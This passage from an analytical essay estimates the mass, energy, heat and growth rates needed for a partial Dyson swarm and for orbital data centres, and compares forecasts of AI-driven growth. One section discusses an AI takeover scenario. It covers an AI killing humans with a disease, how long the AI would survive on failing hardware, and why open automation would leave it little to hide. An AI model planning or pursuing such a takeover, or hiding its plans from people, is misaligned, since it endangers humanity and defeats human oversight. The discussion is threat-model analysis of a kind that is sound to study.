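A partial swarm could supply far more energy than most forecasts require. In June 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX plans to put data centres in orbit, gave a millionth of the Sun's output as an example. That is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, about 20 million times the power humanity used in 2019. It is also about 7,000 times the most that Davidson and colleagues think solar panels on Earth could supply, which is nearly four of the orders of magnitude they expect space to add.

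An ordinary solar cell turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, or some 270 watts per square metre at Earth's distance from the Sun. Producing 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts would therefore take 1.4 × 10¹⁸ square metres of panels. At one kilogram per square metre, their mass would be 1.4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, which is about 1/1,700 of the asteroid belt's mass and about the mass of a single rocky asteroid roughly 100 kilometres across.

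One kilogram per square metre is only a little better than present technology. The lightest panels modelled in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) weigh 1.19 kilograms per square metre, including their supports. Forethought also lists the solar array on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite at 554 kilograms, with an output of about 50 kilowatts. A partial swarm built from such arrays would need 4.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, still less than a five-hundredth of the asteroid belt's mass.

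Running computers on all this power would also require radiators. Forethought estimates that lightweight radiators could shed 175 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, so they would add 1 to 2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms.

The next table compares the one-kilogram version with a complete sphere of the same panels at Earth's distance.

| | A millionth of the Sun's output | Complete sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Panel area | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ m² | 2.8 × 10²³ m² |
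| Mass | 1/1,700 of the asteroid belt | 85% of Mercury |
| Time to lift the material from Mercury, limited by heat | 5 weeks | 13,000 years |
| Time for collisions to destroy it on random orbits | 1,300 years | 2.3 days |
| Doublings from a million tonnes of equipment | 30 | 48 |

The heat-limited times assume 50% efficiency and a surface at 1,000 K, with no added radiators. Matter, heat and collisions cause most of the difficulty for a full swarm, but they are minor problems for a partial swarm with 1/200,000 of the area. The builder still needs machines that copy themselves, because the partial swarm takes 30 doublings, compared with 48 for the full one.

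The construction time therefore depends mostly on how fast industry can grow, which people disagree about widely. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host Rob Wiblin says that some thoughtful people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. If the mass of equipment in space grew at 2% a year, about as fast as rich economies have grown over the past century, the 30 doublings would take over 1,000 years. They would take 80 years at 30% a year, and less than nine years at 1,000%.

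Cotra thinks each side relies on a different part of history. People who expect slow economic growth point out that electricity, television and computers never pushed growth much above 2%. People who expect fast growth point out that the rate has risen many times over in the past ten thousand years. They argue that this happened because more people produced more ideas and more food, which supported still more people. They expect AIs and robots that can make more of themselves to restart this process. Cotra leans towards this side, and says the specific bottlenecks people raise might keep growth below 1,000% but are no reason to expect a ceiling of 2% or even 10%.

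She is right that a bottleneck doesn't have to hold growth at its present rate. But a swarm would take about 220 years at 10% annual growth and nine years at 1,000%, and her argument doesn't establish where in that range growth would be. As a rough example using her dates, suppose robots closed the loop in 2034 and a million tonnes of self-copying machinery were already at work in space, which is a very generous assumption. If that machinery doubled every four to eight months, Binder's central range for automated industry on Earth, the partial swarm would be complete between 2044 and 2054.

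### Data centres in orbit

The closest anyone has come to building a Dyson swarm is a handful of small computers in Earth orbit. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite launched in 2025, carried one Nvidia H100 chip, and a Chinese network has 12 satellites in operation. In early 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. If each had Starlink V3 solar arrays, a million satellites would produce about 50 billion watts, and it would take 7.5 million billion of them to produce a millionth of the Sun's output.

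Forethought examined whether data centres in orbit make economic sense, assuming that AI does not transform the economy first. A solar panel in the right orbit collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth, but launching a kilogram cost about $1,500 when Forethought published its study in May 2026. If that price fell to roughly $250, solar power in space would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth, and at around $100 a whole orbital data centre could compete with one on the ground. Reaching these prices depends almost entirely on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, becoming as reusable as its smaller Falcon.

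Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Forethought thinks three to five years is more realistic, and doubts that orbital data centres will hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030. Its scenarios range from a slow one, in which SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing in 2031, to a fast one, in which up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. US regulators currently allow 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt.

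Forethought estimates that cooling would account for 2 to 5% of the total cost of orbital data centres, though people often say that heat makes them impossible because there is no air to carry it away. It calculates that a panel at 20 °C, radiating from both sides, can shed about 630 watts per square metre. Forethought assumes radiators lighter than any yet flown. Those on the International Space Station shed only about 13 watts per kilogram.

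Repairs are a bigger worry. About 9% of the processors in a large Meta cluster failed per year, and technicians replaced them. Without repairs, a data centre in orbit with the same failure rate would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years. Forethought does not expect repairs in orbit to be feasible for the foreseeable future, but the builder of a swarm would need robots that could mine an asteroid and make replacement chips from it.

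Even 100 gigawatts is nearly four billion times less than a millionth of the Sun's output, a gap of about 32 doublings. More rockets can't close that gap, since lifting the one-kilogram panels from Earth would take over 900 million years at 10,000 Starship launches a year, each carrying 150 tonnes. Orbital data centres could make launches cheap and provide experience with many satellites, but we would learn very little from them about whether machines can copy themselves in space, because every part comes from factories on Earth.

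### Kaveh's argument from logistics

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) also uses physical limits to argue against AI forecasts, but without mentioning megastructures. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible. He complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing.

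Kaveh mainly criticises *AI 2027*, in which the AI kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. He objects that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. He also thinks that nobody, however intelligent, could prepare a simultaneous worldwide attack without someone noticing. In his view, people who worry about AI treat the physical world like a game of chess, where you can be sure that a much better player will beat you even if you don't know how. He thinks skill gives less control over physical materials and unpredictable events than it does over a chess game.

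Binder's estimates support Kaveh on the date. Even if robots did every job, energy output would at first take about four years to double. If AI automated everything at the start of 2028, the world's energy supply would grow by less than half by 2030, so the prairies would be far from full of factories. Defenders of early dates reply that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to robots that can build and run power plants and mines. Growth would then start earlier, but the first doubling would still take years.

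But the killing in *AI 2027* requires much less material than the factories do. A disease spreads by itself, so the attack depends more on biology than on transporting material. The AI times its attack because of the factories, and an AI with a different motive might not wait for them.

After an attack, the AI would need some industry to keep itself running. Kaveh's objection has more force here, since an AI that killed the people who make its chips and run its power stations might not last long. Its survival would depend on how fast its hardware failed. If 9% of its processors failed each year, an AI with a working power supply would lose half of them in about seven years. It could use that time to build a chip industry, so it wouldn't need a complete machine civilisation on the day of the attack. But it would need enough capable robots to maintain the power grid from the start, and nobody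 has robots like that today.

Secrecy may also matter less than Kaveh suggests. As Cotra points out, people who still controlled their AIs would want to automate physical work too. Companies could openly build the robots and factories for profit, and an AI that later turned on them would have little to hide except the weapon. Kaveh's point about detection is strongest when a plan must work everywhere on the first attempt, because nobody can rehearse a worldwide attack and a partial failure would leave survivors who knew what had happened.

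Kaveh therefore has a good case that there will be no machine civilisation by 2030, and a weaker one that there will be no extinction by then. His case for the "Probably Ever" in his title is much weaker, because slow logistics only delay a project, and every year of open automation would leave an AI with less to move.

The limits on Dyson spheres fit his chess comparison only partly. A ringworld that relies on its own tension is like a lost position in chess, because even the best engineer would fail to build it. A swarm is the opposite case, since it lets a builder who can't make a rigid shell reach the same goal.

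### Which limits a cleverer builder could get around

The table sorts the main limits into laws of nature, design limits and technology gaps.

| Limit | Kind | What a cleverer builder could do |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | Law | Nothing, except use other stars or another energy source |
| Lifting a kilogram from Mercury takes 9 megajoules | Law | Lift less, or mine smaller bodies |
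| Waste heat must leave through a surface | Law | Waste less, run hotter, add radiators or spread out |
| Light takes 17 minutes to cross a swarm at Earth's distance | Law | Divide the work into local pieces |
| Erasing a bit releases heat | Law | Erase fewer bits |
| Chemical bonds are too weak for a ringworld or rigid shell | Design | Build a swarm |
| Collisions destroy a full swarm on random orbits | Design | Arrange the orbits and keep steering |
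| Heavy collectors from Mercury take thousands of years | Design | Make them lighter, or add radiators |
| Present solar cells would use up the silver | Design | Use aluminium, mirrors or heat engines |
| No factory makes all its own parts from rock | Technology | Probably develop one, after many experiments |
| Nobody can mass-produce working foil collectors | Technology | Probably learn to, or accept heavier ones |
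| Industry can double only so fast | Law and technology | Approach the physical minimum, but not beat it |

Intelligence can't change the laws of physics, but a better design reduces the material the builder has to lift and the heat it has to shed. Human engineers and physicists have already found ways around all the design limits in the table, at least on paper. Optimists therefore don't need to assume that a superintelligence will find a way around them, but they still have to assume that somebody can turn the paper designs into working machines.

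Closing the technology gaps takes experiments as well as thought, and some experiments can't be hurried. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so a designer who needs to see how one batch performs before improving the next gets about four attempts a year. A million highly capable AIs could test far more variations in each batch and learn more from the results, but they would still have to wait for each batch to be made. Simulations can replace some of these tests, though less reliably for machinery that has to work in dust and vacuum at several hundred degrees.

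Copying time is the limit that better engineering could reduce most. The 30 doublings needed to reach a millionth of the Sun's output would take 15,000 years at the rate of Freitas's probe, 30 years at that of NASA's lunar factory and 14 months at that of Binder's minimal solar power system. All three obey the same physical laws, so the range comes from different designs and assumptions about what the machines could do. Nobody has built any of them, so no measurements show which is closest to what a superhuman engineer could achieve.
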